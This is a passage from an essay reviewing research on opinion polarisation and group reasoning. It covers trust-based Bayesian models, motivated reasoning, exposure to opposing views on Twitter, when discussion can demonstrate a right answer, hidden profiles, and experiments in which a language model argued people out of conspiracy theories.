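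The twins with fixed trust never polarised, but the settings nearly guaranteed this, because each twin received about five pieces of evidence and needed a surplus of 11 on one side to be 99.9 per cent sure. However, when Hahn and colleagues raised the chance of receiving evidence from 10 to 50 per cent and reduced communication, the people who talked were still more polarised than their twins.

### Scientists who doubt each other's data

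The source in the example was a stranger, but scientists often know what a colleague believes before they read that colleague's results. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall modelled such a community, using the dispute over chronic Lyme disease as an illustration. Their simulated scientists are less certain of a colleague's data the further that colleague's beliefs are from their own.

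The scientists revise their beliefs using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, which *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) also uses. Each scientist works out what she would believe if the reported result were genuine and what she would believe if it were not, then averages the two, weighted by how much she trusts the report.

Suppose a researcher thinks it 20 per cent likely that a new drug is better than the old one. A colleague reports a result that would occur 75 per cent of the time if the drug were better and 25 per cent of the time if it were not. If she were certain that the report was correct, she would move to 43 per cent, and if she were certain that it was wrong, she would drop to 8 per cent. If she is 60 per cent confident in the report, she moves to 29 per cent. At 35 per cent confidence she stays at 20, because 35 per cent is the probability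 she would have given to such a result before hearing about it. If her confidence in the colleague's reports stays at that level, more reports of the same result will not change her mind.

Communities in the model can therefore settle into stable camps. O'Connor and Weatherall stress that this can happen without bad researchers, industry money or motivated reasoning. Their simulated scientists mistrust data only from those who disagree with them. Since all the scientists are equally competent, the data they discard through distrust is always good. In a real field, some researchers are less reliable than others, and ignoring them may be sensible.

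In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, the simulated scientists have beliefs about several questions, and their trust in each other depends on all of those beliefs. Two scientists who disagree about one subject can then learn less from each other about another, much as A's and B's disagreement about the first claim divided them on the second.

Even careful arguers can polarise without distrusting each other. In *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, Kopecky (2025) simulated people who take turns adding arguments to a shared map of a debate and keep their own beliefs consistent with it. The population polarised when everyone argued only from their own point of view, most strongly when people kept fortifying their own beliefs, and depolarised when they argued with the beliefs of others in mind. Kopecky concludes that polarisation among humans is not necessarily evidence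 that anyone has reasoned badly.

### Dorst's defence of predictable polarisation

People can often foresee which way their opinions will move. Someone who joins a vegetarian society can expect to be surer in a year that eating fish is wrong. In standard Bayesian theory, which describes how ideal reasoners revise probabilities, such a predictable shift is irrational. If she expects the evidence to raise her probability, she should raise it now. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one.

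The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that this requirement fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is not obvious. The main source of ambiguity he discusses is searching one's own mind for something, such as a flaw in an argument. Suppose a reader thinks it 50 per cent likely that an argument has a flaw, and would spot half of all flaws. If she finds one, she becomes certain that the argument is flawed. If she finds none, under standard theory she should lower her estimate to one third. She will find a flaw a quarter of the time, so her average estimate afterwards is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, which is 50 per cent again.

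But if she finds nothing, she may struggle to tell how much this means, because she does not know how good she is at spotting flaws. Suppose she cautiously stays at 45 per cent. Her average probability that the argument is flawed is then about 59 per cent after searching, so she can predict that searching will make her surer that it is flawed. Searching still improves her accuracy, because her average squared error, a common measure of how far probabilities are from the truth, falls from 0.25 to 0.18. Two camps that each search the other's arguments for flaws could drift apart in this way, although all their members expect searching to make them more accurate. An experiment by Dorst supported the polarising effect of such searches, and his simulations showed how they could produce both confirmation bias and group polarisation.

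Dorst accepts that his argument requires rejecting standard Bayesian assumptions. A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, defends them. On the standard view, the reader who stayed at 45 per cent made a mistake, since dropping to one third would have reduced her average error further, to 0.17. The disagreement is largely about whom the word "rational" should describe. An ideal reasoner would have dropped to one third, but Dorst's argument is about people who cannot tell what their evidence supports. It is more convincing as a description of what they can reasonably do than of the best possible response.

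### Do people polarise because they want to be right?

The usual psychological explanation, which is less generous, is motivated reasoning, in which people look harder for faults in evidence they dislike because they want their own side to be right. In the best-known experiment, as Hahn and colleagues recount, Charles Lord and his colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented journal articles, one indicating that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Participants found the article that agreed with them more convincing and spotted flaws in the other more readily. Although the evidence was mixed, both sides became more extreme.

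Hahn and colleagues point out that accuracy-minded people could behave like this if they differed in their background knowledge, and so in how much weight they gave to each study. Judging sources by whether they say what one expects would not be enough. If A hears one unfamiliar source assert the claim and an equally unfamiliar one deny it, the two cancel out. A comes to trust the first source more, but stays exactly 80 per cent confident in the claim. To explain why participants became more extreme, we have to assume either that they already had different beliefs about what makes a study good, or that their reasoning was motivated. The experiment does not show which.

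Assigning people to a side at random avoids the problem because their side then doesn't depend on their earlier beliefs. *Self-Persuasion* studied two international debating competitions, where debaters learn which side they must argue shortly before a debate. Their factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side even though they were rewarded for truthful answers, and they became more willing to donate to charities aligned with it. One explanation is that they wanted to persuade others. But debaters also prepare by collecting arguments for their side, so some of the shift could come from the one-sidedness of those arguments.

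The evidence hardest to explain without bias comes from a task unrelated to politics. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to classify coloured shapes as "blaps" or not. The correct answers were fixed in advance but followed no rule, so participants could only guess. Between shapes, they gave their opinions on political statements. Alongside each of their answers, they saw the answer of one of four other "participants", which were in fact computer programs. Two of the programs agreed with them on 80 per cent of the political statements and two on 20 per cent. In each pair, one program got 80 per cent of the shapes right and the other 50 per cent.

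Participants then chose whose answer to see before settling on their own. They had been told that accuracy could earn them a bonus. With no preference, they would have picked each source 25 per cent of the time. The table shows their choices and their ratings of how good each source was at the task. It covers the 97 people in the first experiment who passed a test on which sources were politically similar to them.

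| Politics | Accuracy on shapes | Rated competence (0–100) | How often chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| Similar | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| Different | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| Different | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Marks and colleagues found in two samples that participants preferred a political ally who was guessing to an opponent who was usually right. The researchers attribute this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect influences how we judge them in others.

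A few doubts about political opponents could not justify this choice, because participants had seen each source classify 20 shapes and had learned each time whether it was right. A score of 16 out of 20 is about 47 times as likely from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time as from one that is guessing. Participants had to remember the records of four sources while answering political questions, so poor memory may explain part of the result, but not why the errors favoured allies. The result may not hold for everyone, since 57 of the original 154 participants failed the test and went no further. Those who remained did take accuracy into account, choosing the accurate opponent almost twice as often as the inaccurate one.

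### Contact with the other side

Hearing both sides does not necessarily prevent division. In *Republic.com* and later work, Sunstein worried that the internet would let people avoid their opponents altogether. Karlsen and colleagues questioned this picture in *Echo chamber and trench warfare dynamics in online debates* (2017). Their survey respondents reported discussing issues online with people who held opposing views. In their experiments, arguments that contradicted people's attitudes reinforced those attitudes about as much as arguments that confirmed them. Karlsen and colleagues compare this to trench warfare, in which both sides dig in under fire. Neutral arguments that presented both sides reinforced attitudes less, so the researchers thought online debate might still help people learn.

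Later studies of behaviour fit the comparison. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder et al., 2023) reports three experiments with 320 German students, in which forum users were more likely to reply to a comment the more it conflicted with their own attitude. *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) argues that earlier research on echo chambers gave contradictory results because it did not separate friendly interactions from hostile ones. The paper separates them in Twitter discussion of a Dutch cultural controversy and finds that conflict characterised the polarised debate more than isolation did. These studies describe whom people engage with, but do not establish that the hostile replies made anyone's opinions more extreme.

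For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month. They did not reveal that the messages would come from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Before and after the month, participants rated how much they agreed with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale.

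The Republicans whom Bail and colleagues selected, including those who declined the offer, became more conservative by 0.12 points on average. The Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. For Republicans who could answer every question about the messages, the estimate is 0.60 points. This larger estimate deserves caution because it is based on 53 people and on a method that attributes the whole effect to them, although Republicans who read only some of the messages may also have changed.

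Bail and colleagues could not tell why the Republicans moved. The cause may have been the opposing views, seeing more political content, or dislike of the prominent people whose messages they saw. They warn that the result may not hold for other countries, for independents, for people who rarely use Twitter, or for contact between ordinary people. The scale measured opinions about policy, so we also cannot tell from the experiment whether anyone moved away from the truth.

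Several of these cautions turned out to matter, because backfire of the kind Bail and colleagues found is possible but is not the normal result of hearing the other side. In a later experiment, Americans exposed to extreme websites from the opposing side did not adopt more extreme views on policy. When researchers paired 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute online chats about a contentious issue, their sympathy for the other party rose, though less so in pairs who disagreed more strongly, and their opinions did not measurably change. Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2022), in *Exiting the Echo Chamber*, put people into random discussion groups before a vote. Participants changed their opinions and votes when they met opposing views with strong enough arguments, but they also showed what the researchers call a "double standard" in how they treated arguments. A review by the Royal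 Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concludes that in the United States both like-minded and opposing content could polarise partisans.

Whether contact helps may depend on how the camps feel about each other. Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, modelled two parties whose members copy their own side's choices and do the opposite of the other side's. If the parties are the same size and everyone gives both equal attention, they can reach consensus only if the pull of their own side is stronger than their aversion to the other. They therefore cannot agree if the pull is 0.5 and the aversion is 1. But if people give 80 per cent of their attention to their own side, the pull counts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the aversion for 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and consensus becomes possible. In such a society, more contact between the parties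 increases division.

The model assumes this hostile reaction, so it cannot show how common the reaction is. Consensus in the model would also be weak evidence, because when both parties start with the same mixture of opinions and go on to agree, they adopt whichever choice was initially more popular, whether or not it was better.

### What lasting division is evidence of

In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, populations split over a claim even though it was always either true or false. So people can stay divided for reasons unrelated to whether a question has an answer. They may have started with different views of how probable the claim was, learned to trust different sources, discussed the question mostly with allies, or taken pride in resisting the other side.

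Suppose an observer thinks it 50 per cent likely that some heated question is objective. She thinks the disagreement is 95 per cent likely to last if the question is not objective, and 80 per cent likely to last even if it is, because many things can keep people disagreeing. If the disagreement does last, her probability that the question is not objective should rise only from 50 to 54 per cent.

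Lasting division would be stronger evidence that a question has no objective answer if it were rare on objective questions. It may be rare among people who trust the same instruments and check each other's results. Disagreement that survived those conditions would deserve more attention than disagreement between two online camps that reject each other's sources. Mackie's argument about morality depends on disagreement of the first kind.

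Division does not suggest that a right answer exists. The Colorado groups moved apart on global warming, where much of the dispute is about facts, and on civil unions, where most of it is about values. Someone who knew only that the groups had moved apart could not tell which subject they had discussed.

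## Which questions discussion can settle

Whether argument can end a disagreement depends partly on the question. If Mary and Susan disagree about the cube root of 2,197, Mary can show Susan that 13 × 13 × 13 equals 2,197, but she has nothing comparable to show if they disagree about vegetable cream cheese. Psychologists say such questions differ in demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right.

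### Four conditions for showing that an answer is right

In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions under which one member of a group can do this, which Levine and Smith summarise in *Group Cognition*:

1. The members share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, for working out the answer.
2. They have enough information to derive the answer within that system.
3. Members who do not have the right answer can recognise it when someone presents it.
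4. At least one member has the right answer, along with the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Mary's calculation meets all four. It would fail if Susan had never learned to multiply, or if Mary had guessed 13 and could not say why.

A question can have a right answer that nobody can demonstrate. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, but Levine and Smith point out that jurors often lack the information to prove to each other which is true. A group can also demonstrate a false answer if its shared system is mistaken. Two astrologers can prove to each other what a birth chart predicts, because they accept the same rules for reading it.

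The conditions suit a single puzzle better than a long-running job. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* argues that the concept, as it stands, does not fit ongoing teams well when their members differ in expertise and work on complex tasks. A specialist in such a team may have the right answer, but colleagues who cannot follow the proof have to decide whether to trust her.

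### How many members have to be right

Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from "intellective" tasks, such as algebra, which have a demonstrably correct answer, to "judgmental" tasks, such as choosing a verdict or ranking paintings, where the group can only try to agree. Researchers can estimate where a task lies on this scale by checking how many members must start with the right answer for the group to finish with it.

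On algebra problems, one member with the right answer is usually enough to convince the group, a pattern that Laughlin and Ellis called "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, the group usually needs two such members, because one person who knows what a rare word means cannot prove it, but a second can confirm it. On judgmental tasks such as mock trials, the larger faction tends to get its way.

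These patterns lead to different results. Suppose one person in five can answer a question alone, and we put people into groups of five at random. If one correct member is enough, 67 per cent of the groups will get it right. If a group needs two, 26 per cent will, and if it needs a majority, only 6 per cent will.

Levine and Smith give four reasons why larger factions win on judgmental tasks. The larger faction has more arguments and speaking time, it can reward and punish people socially, people in the minority feel insecure, and a group that wants to finish does so fastest by agreeing with the side closest to unanimity. Of these, only the arguments bear on whether the faction is right.

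Even children have some sense of when discussion helps. In *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, Richardson and Keil (2022) asked 80 children aged 7 to 10 and 40 adults how a boy should get advice from five people. For puzzles such as a small sudoku, all ages thought it more helpful for the five to talk and give him one answer. For questions about popularity, such as the world's favourite fruit, adults and older children thought the five should answer separately, while younger children had no clear preference.

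### Placing the three example questions

Whether unemployment rose under a given government is close to the intellective end of the scale, once people agree on a definition and the dates to compare. Someone can post the right table for the others to read. This breaks down if one camp thinks the statistical office falsifies its figures, because the two sides no longer accept the same source. Whether the government caused the rise is much harder to demonstrate, because nobody can observe the same country under a different government.

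Whether fish feel pain is an intermediate case. Biologists can show each other which nerves a fish has and how it behaves after an injury. But they do not agree on which findings would establish pain, so the first two conditions are only partly met.

A card game that Laughlin used in his experiments has a similar mixture. The experimenter thinks of a rule, such as "diamonds", and lays down a card that fits it, say the four of diamonds. The group might guess that the rule is "fours" and test this by playing the four of spades. The experimenter says that it doesn't fit, which refutes the guess. Any member can demonstrate that a guess conflicts with the cards on the table, but nobody can demonstrate which of the remaining guesses to test next, and groups often settle that by majority. A member who proposes the correct rule still usually prevails, because no later card can refute it. Researchers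 on fish pain can likewise rule out some answers before they can prove one, if they keep collecting evidence.

The question of whether it is wrong to eat fish belongs near the judgmental end of the scale. A vegetarian can show that an angler has a fact wrong or has contradicted himself, but they share no system from which the answer follows. The question's place on the scale does not show whether this is because there is no moral fact or because people have not found a way to prove it.

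### Reasoning problems in groups

The best-known evidence that discussion can uncover a right answer comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards must be turned over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

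The right answer is the A and the 7, though many people choose the A and the 4. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7, but nothing behind the 4 could.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that when David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to small groups in 1998, 70 to 80 per cent of participants solved it, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of people working alone. The puzzle fits Laughlin and Ellis's conditions well because most people miss the answer but can follow the explanation, and they need no information beyond what the puzzle provides.

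Trouche and colleagues found a similar improvement on a different logic problem. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The right answer is yes, and it holds in both possible cases. If Linda is unmarried, the married person is Paul, who is looking at her. If she is married, she is that person herself, because she is looking at Patrick. Most people reply that we cannot tell, because we do not know whether Linda is married.

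Among 87 Swiss students, 22 per cent solved this problem alone and 63 per cent after discussing it in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had the correct answer beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, a single student persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Another three groups found the solution although no member had started with it.

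The researchers left out a twelfth group, which did not adopt the right answer even though one of its students had it. Its members had argued that "married" and "not married" do not cover everyone, since widowed people and those in civil unions may be neither. They understood the logic but did not share the concepts that the puzzle assumes.

Afterwards, students worked alone on two new versions of the problem. In one, the answer really was "cannot be determined", so anyone who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had succeeded, 31 solved both. Some of the rest had probably agreed with the right answer without fully understanding it.

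### Arguments and confidence

The students may have simply followed whoever sounded surest, without weighing the arguments. Trouche and colleagues tested this by showing people a printed argument against the answer they had just given, with no tone of voice or expression of certainty. Of 166 people with the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem, 39 per cent switched to the right one, while none of the 19 with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

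People who had been more confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. The researchers also changed the question so that the same argument no longer proved its conclusion, and only one person in 26 was persuaded by it. So people were responding to the logic, not just to how clever the argument sounded.

In four of the 11 groups of Swiss students, the member with the right answer was not the most confident, but the group adopted that answer anyway. Confidence had more influence in other studies. In a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs working on easy mathematical problems gave the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in seven of the 12 where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, also found that confidence mattered more than correctness, partly because a lone member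 with the right answer often kept quiet if she was unsure of it.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions explain some of this difference, because someone who picks the right option by luck will have little confidence and no argument, and so fails the fourth condition. They therefore counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it. But luck cannot explain one of their results. When ten-year-olds discussed a problem about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member ended up with the right answer, even though the correct members could explain their answers. Some of the children may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. Aramovich and Larson add that few studies have observed the discussions directly, so it remains unclear how often correct members demonstrate that they are right.

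The subject matter also affects whether a good argument persuades a group. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, gave Argentine students short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. An argument such as "all cats are animals, some animals live in houses, so some cats live in houses" is invalid even though its conclusion is true. On arguments about neutral facts, students averaged 71 per cent alone and 78 per cent in groups. The truth-wins pattern, in which one correct member is enough for the group to answer correctly, fitted the groups' answers best overall, but a lone correct member convinced the group only 27 per cent of the time. Three quarters of the failures to convince came from a single invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

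In a further study, Massolo and Traversi kept the same logical forms but used conclusions about abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020 after a bitter debate. Groups again did better than individuals, scoring 77 per cent against 67, but now the majority pattern fitted best. Accuracy on valid arguments rose from 66 to 92 per cent when the conclusion matched a student's own view, and from 65 to 75 per cent when it did not. The logic was no harder to demonstrate than before, but the students were less willing or able to recognise it. Since 92 per cent of them favoured abortion rights, the experiment does not show what would happen in evenly divided groups.

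### What groups fail to mention

In these puzzles, everyone has the information needed to find the answer. In many real decisions, people know different things, and the group can use all of this information only if they share what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus began studying this in 1985, using tasks that researchers now call hidden profiles.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, and there are six facts in favour of Alice and three in favour of Ben. All three people know the facts about Ben, but each knows only two of the facts about Alice, and no two people know the same one. The facts each person knows therefore favour Ben by three to two, but if they pooled what they know, the facts would favour Alice by six to three.

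Groups in such experiments often choose Ben. Levine and Smith report plentiful evidence that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Chance explains part of this. If each of three members has a 40 per cent probability of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know will come up 78 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 40 per cent of the time.

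But groups are also more likely to repeat a shared fact once someone has mentioned it, which chance does not explain. People remember shared facts more easily, trust them more because others can confirm them, and think better of themselves and each other when discussing them. Under Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, a shared fact is easier to demonstrate. If only one person has read that Alice once rescued a failing project, the others have to take that person's word for it.

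Another explanation, from some psychologists, is that members form a preference from what they know at the start, then contribute and vote according to it. If so, keeping people from making up their minds too early would help more than getting them to share more facts.

Levine and Smith, however, cite experiments in which the bias weakened when members knew who was an expert on what, when leaders repeated facts that only one person had raised, and when the discussion lasted longer. It also weakened when the researchers presented the task as having a demonstrably correct answer. People may keep looking for missing information if they believe there is a solution to find, but stop once they agree if they think they are only making a choice.

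In Bauer and Haret's model, the majority never had a reason to disclose its evidence. Hidden profiles add a further problem, because even people with every reason to share what they know tend to leave it out. An unfamiliar fact from a single commenter probably fares even worse on a platform where readers reward familiar points with votes, although the laboratory experiments did not test this.

### Breaking a question into parts

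Online groups can sometimes make their reasoning easier to check. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people in Argentina estimated quantities such as the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. Groups of four discussed each question in a text chatroom for up to five minutes and tried to agree on a figure.

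A group can estimate a number in two ways. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres high. They might drop the highest and lowest guesses and average the rest, which gives 350 metres. Or they might set their guesses aside and reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, which also gives 350 metres. The second way is often called the Fermi method, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

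The first study had 125 groups. To compare different questions, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured errors relative to the spread of individual guesses. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' initial guesses, so the groups had not simply averaged those guesses. Ten trained raters then read the conversations. Groups that broke the problem into parts (the Fermi method) tended to have smaller errors, and groups that combined their guesses tended to have larger ones, but both correlations were weak (−0.20 and 0.16). The groups that used the Fermi method had not started out with better guesses.

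The comparison of 0.72 with 1.18 doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the groups also had extra time to think. The correlation also doesn't show that breaking a problem into parts causes better estimates. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 60 groups, telling half to break the problem into smaller estimates and the other half to share and combine their initial guesses. Groups that broke the problem down had smaller errors, but the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Although it was statistically significant, the confidence interval for its size included zero. The experiment also had no groups without instructions, so the difference could be partly because the instruction to combine guesses made people's estimates worse.

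In the third study, 160 people learned the Fermi method. Half used it in groups of four, and half used it alone, writing out their reasoning in an empty chatroom. Both halves improved on their first guesses, but those who worked in groups ended with smaller individual errors, again by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also used more phrases such as "too much" and "better", which suggests they were correcting each other's figures.

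If someone says only that the tower is 500 metres high, the others can learn that they disagree with her, but not which assumption to correct. If she says that it has 100 storeys, each five metres high, they can object that few storeys are that high. Breaking an estimate into parts therefore helps the members recognise an error and gives them something they can demonstrate.

These participants had no stake in the height of a monument, and everyone knew a correct figure existed. The researchers doubt whether the result extends to yes-or-no questions or to decisions that require advice or planning. The result would be more useful in a dispute over, say, the cost of a policy, where people might accept each other's estimates for some parts and find that they disagree about only one.

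### Evidence and the form of the conversation

The best evidence about people who are strongly committed to their answer comes from experiments in which an AI system argued against conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them. A language model summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rated the sentence again after a short written conversation in which the model tried to change their mind.

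The same researchers had already shown that such conversations reduce belief. In their new experiments, they changed one feature at a time to find out why. The table gives the average fall in belief that Costello and colleagues measured. The average starting rating was 81.8 in the first study and 80.7 in the second.

| Version of the conversation | Participants | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
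| **Study 1** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Study 2** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, with no dialogue | 364 | 11.8 |
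| Dialogue on an unrelated subject | 203 | 1.4 |

Of the versions in which the AI addressed the conspiracy theory, only the one without facts and reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. In that version the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it used stories, comparisons and appeals to sympathy for the victims of the events. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The amount of information doesn't seem to matter much, since the short replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well.

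Presenting the exchange as a debate made little difference. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, telling people to argue to win or to learn changed how far they thought a question had one right answer. The results do not conflict, because Fisher's participants argued with another person and the researchers measured a different kind of belief. Costello and colleagues could also detect only differences of at least about six or seven points in their first study, so a competitive setting might have made the AI a few points less persuasive without their noticing. Their participants argued with a machine and had no audience, which is a much milder conflict than a public quarrel.

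Back-and-forth dialogue seems to add something, though less than the evidence does. A single message responding to the participant's own reasons kept an estimated 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 per cent. In the logic experiments, printed arguments convinced around 40 per cent of people who had been wrong, whereas every group with a correct member in the Swiss experiment adopted the right answer. In a live discussion, people can ask questions and hear the argument in different words. But the groups also had to reach a consensus, so some members may have agreed without being convinced.

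The AI could draw on far more information than a typical opponent. Someone who believes the Moon landings were staged may make several specific claims about shadows and flags, and few of her friends will be able to answer them all. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Another experiment they cite found a similar fall in belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI more, but among those with little trust in it, belief still fell by about 11 points more than in the comparison group.

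These results strongly suggest that committed believers don't simply ignore evidence. Bail and colleagues found a different result on Twitter, where Republicans who followed an account with opposing views became slightly more conservative. This may be because that account's messages were written for the general public, while the AI replied to each reader's own reasons, but the two experiments also differed in subject, length and source.

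Most participants still believed their theory after talking with the AI. In the first study, 16.5 per cent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side after the standard dialogue, compared with 5.7 per cent after the version without facts. In the second study, 23 per cent made the same move after the full dialogue. The version without facts removed several things at once, including sources, precise claims and reasoned objections, so we cannot tell which mattered most.

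Lower belief in a conspiracy theory is an improvement only if the theory is false, and some conspiracies are real. The AI always argued against the theory, so the experiments show that factual arguments persuade people, but not that they lead people towards the truth. Costello and colleagues cite studies in which factual claims also made AI systems more persuasive about British political issues and about which candidate to support in Canadian and Polish elections. Preferring one candidate to another is partly a matter of values, and someone can choose accurate facts that all favour one side.

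The logic experiments give stronger evidence on this point because they included arguments for the wrong answer, which persuaded almost nobody who already had the right one. However, readers could check every step of the logic puzzles themselves, whereas a reader of the AI's message about the Moon landings has to trust that its facts are correct and that it hasn't left out facts that point the other way.

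## Accuracy in divided crowds and online platforms

People online often see others' opinions without the reasons behind them, as in a poll result or a row of ratings, and many shift their own opinion towards what they see. In the group logic puzzles, by contrast, one person could prove the answer to the rest. Whether shifting towards others' opinions makes a crowd more accurate depends on whose opinions have influence and on how people's errors were distributed before they saw what others thought.

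### The averaging model

The standard model of this process was published in 1974 by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person starts with an estimate and, in every round, replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to, usually including her own. The weights represent trust and stay fixed. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, the estimates normally converge on one figure, because repeated averaging lowers the highest estimates and raises the lowest.

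That figure is the average of the starting estimates, weighted by each person's influence. Suppose the true value is 100, and Ann estimates 60, Ben 90, Carla 110 and Dan 140. With equal influence, they settle on 100. If Ann has an influence of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, they settle on 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 110 + 0.1 × 140 = 76. All four agree in both cases, so an outsider who saw only the final answers could not tell which was accurate.

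A person's influence can be much larger than the trust others place in them. Suppose Ann gives 85 per cent of the weight to her own estimate and 5 per cent to each of three others, while each of them gives 65 per cent to their own and 35 per cent to hers. Each of them gives Ann only 35 per cent, but her influence on the outcome is 0.7. The others count her view repeatedly, because they hear it again in each round after it has already shaped their own.

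Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a large crowd of such people reaches the right answer. They assume that each person's initial estimate is the true value plus an independent error with a mean of zero. The consensus then approaches the truth as the crowd grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero, because otherwise that person's error still affects the consensus however large the crowd becomes.

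When all contacts are mutual and people listen equally to each of theirs, a person's influence on the consensus is her number of contacts divided by the sum of everybody's. In a forum where 1,000 members each have mutual contact with two neighbours and the same moderator, the moderator has 1,000 contacts and each member has three, so the moderator's influence is 1,000 out of 4,000, or a quarter. With a million members it is still a quarter. A handful of newspapers can distort the consensus in the same way if everyone gives them some attention, even indirectly. Golub and Jackson note that how fast a group reaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right.

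Their condition removes personal errors but not shared ones. As with the jury theorem, a crowd whose members have all seen the same misleading evidence stays wrong, no matter how equal their influence is.

DeGroot's model also explains lasting division poorly, because connected people in it nearly always end up agreeing. In later "bounded confidence" models, people listen only to those whose opinions are close enough to their own. If the limit is a difference of 25, Ben and Carla both move to 100, while Ann stays at 60 and Dan at 140. The crowd's average is still exactly right, but half its members remain 40 away from the truth.

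Researchers have seldom checked these models against behaviour. A survey of the field, *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), lists no empirical evidence for DeGroot's model or for the main bounded confidence models. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports data that many averaging models fail to explain. In two online events, participants from 32 countries discussed technology policy in small groups. On 97 per cent of the questions in one event and 93 per cent in the other, discussion changed the order of participants from least to most in favour more than answering the survey twice without discussion did. In a third event, opinions moved further in the direction speakers supported when the speakers gave better justifications. So people who talk do more than drift towards an average. However, the questions were about policy, and the researchers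 measured opinions, not accuracy.

### Seeing other people's answers

The averaging model fits best where people exchange only numbers. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In Zurich, 144 students in 12 groups of 12 sat alone at computers and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and no information about the others' answers for the remaining two. They earned money for any estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones.

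The ordinary average was inaccurate for these groups because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The students' first estimates of the murders averaged 838, but the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which treats half and double the true value as equally large errors, and got 174.

Students who saw others' answers converged, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The convergence left the true value nearer the edge of the range of answers, so someone consulting the group would have been more likely to look in the wrong place. It also made the students more confident, although the group had not become more reliable.

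It would be easy to conclude that seeing other answers taught the students nothing, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. For any set of estimates,

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity,

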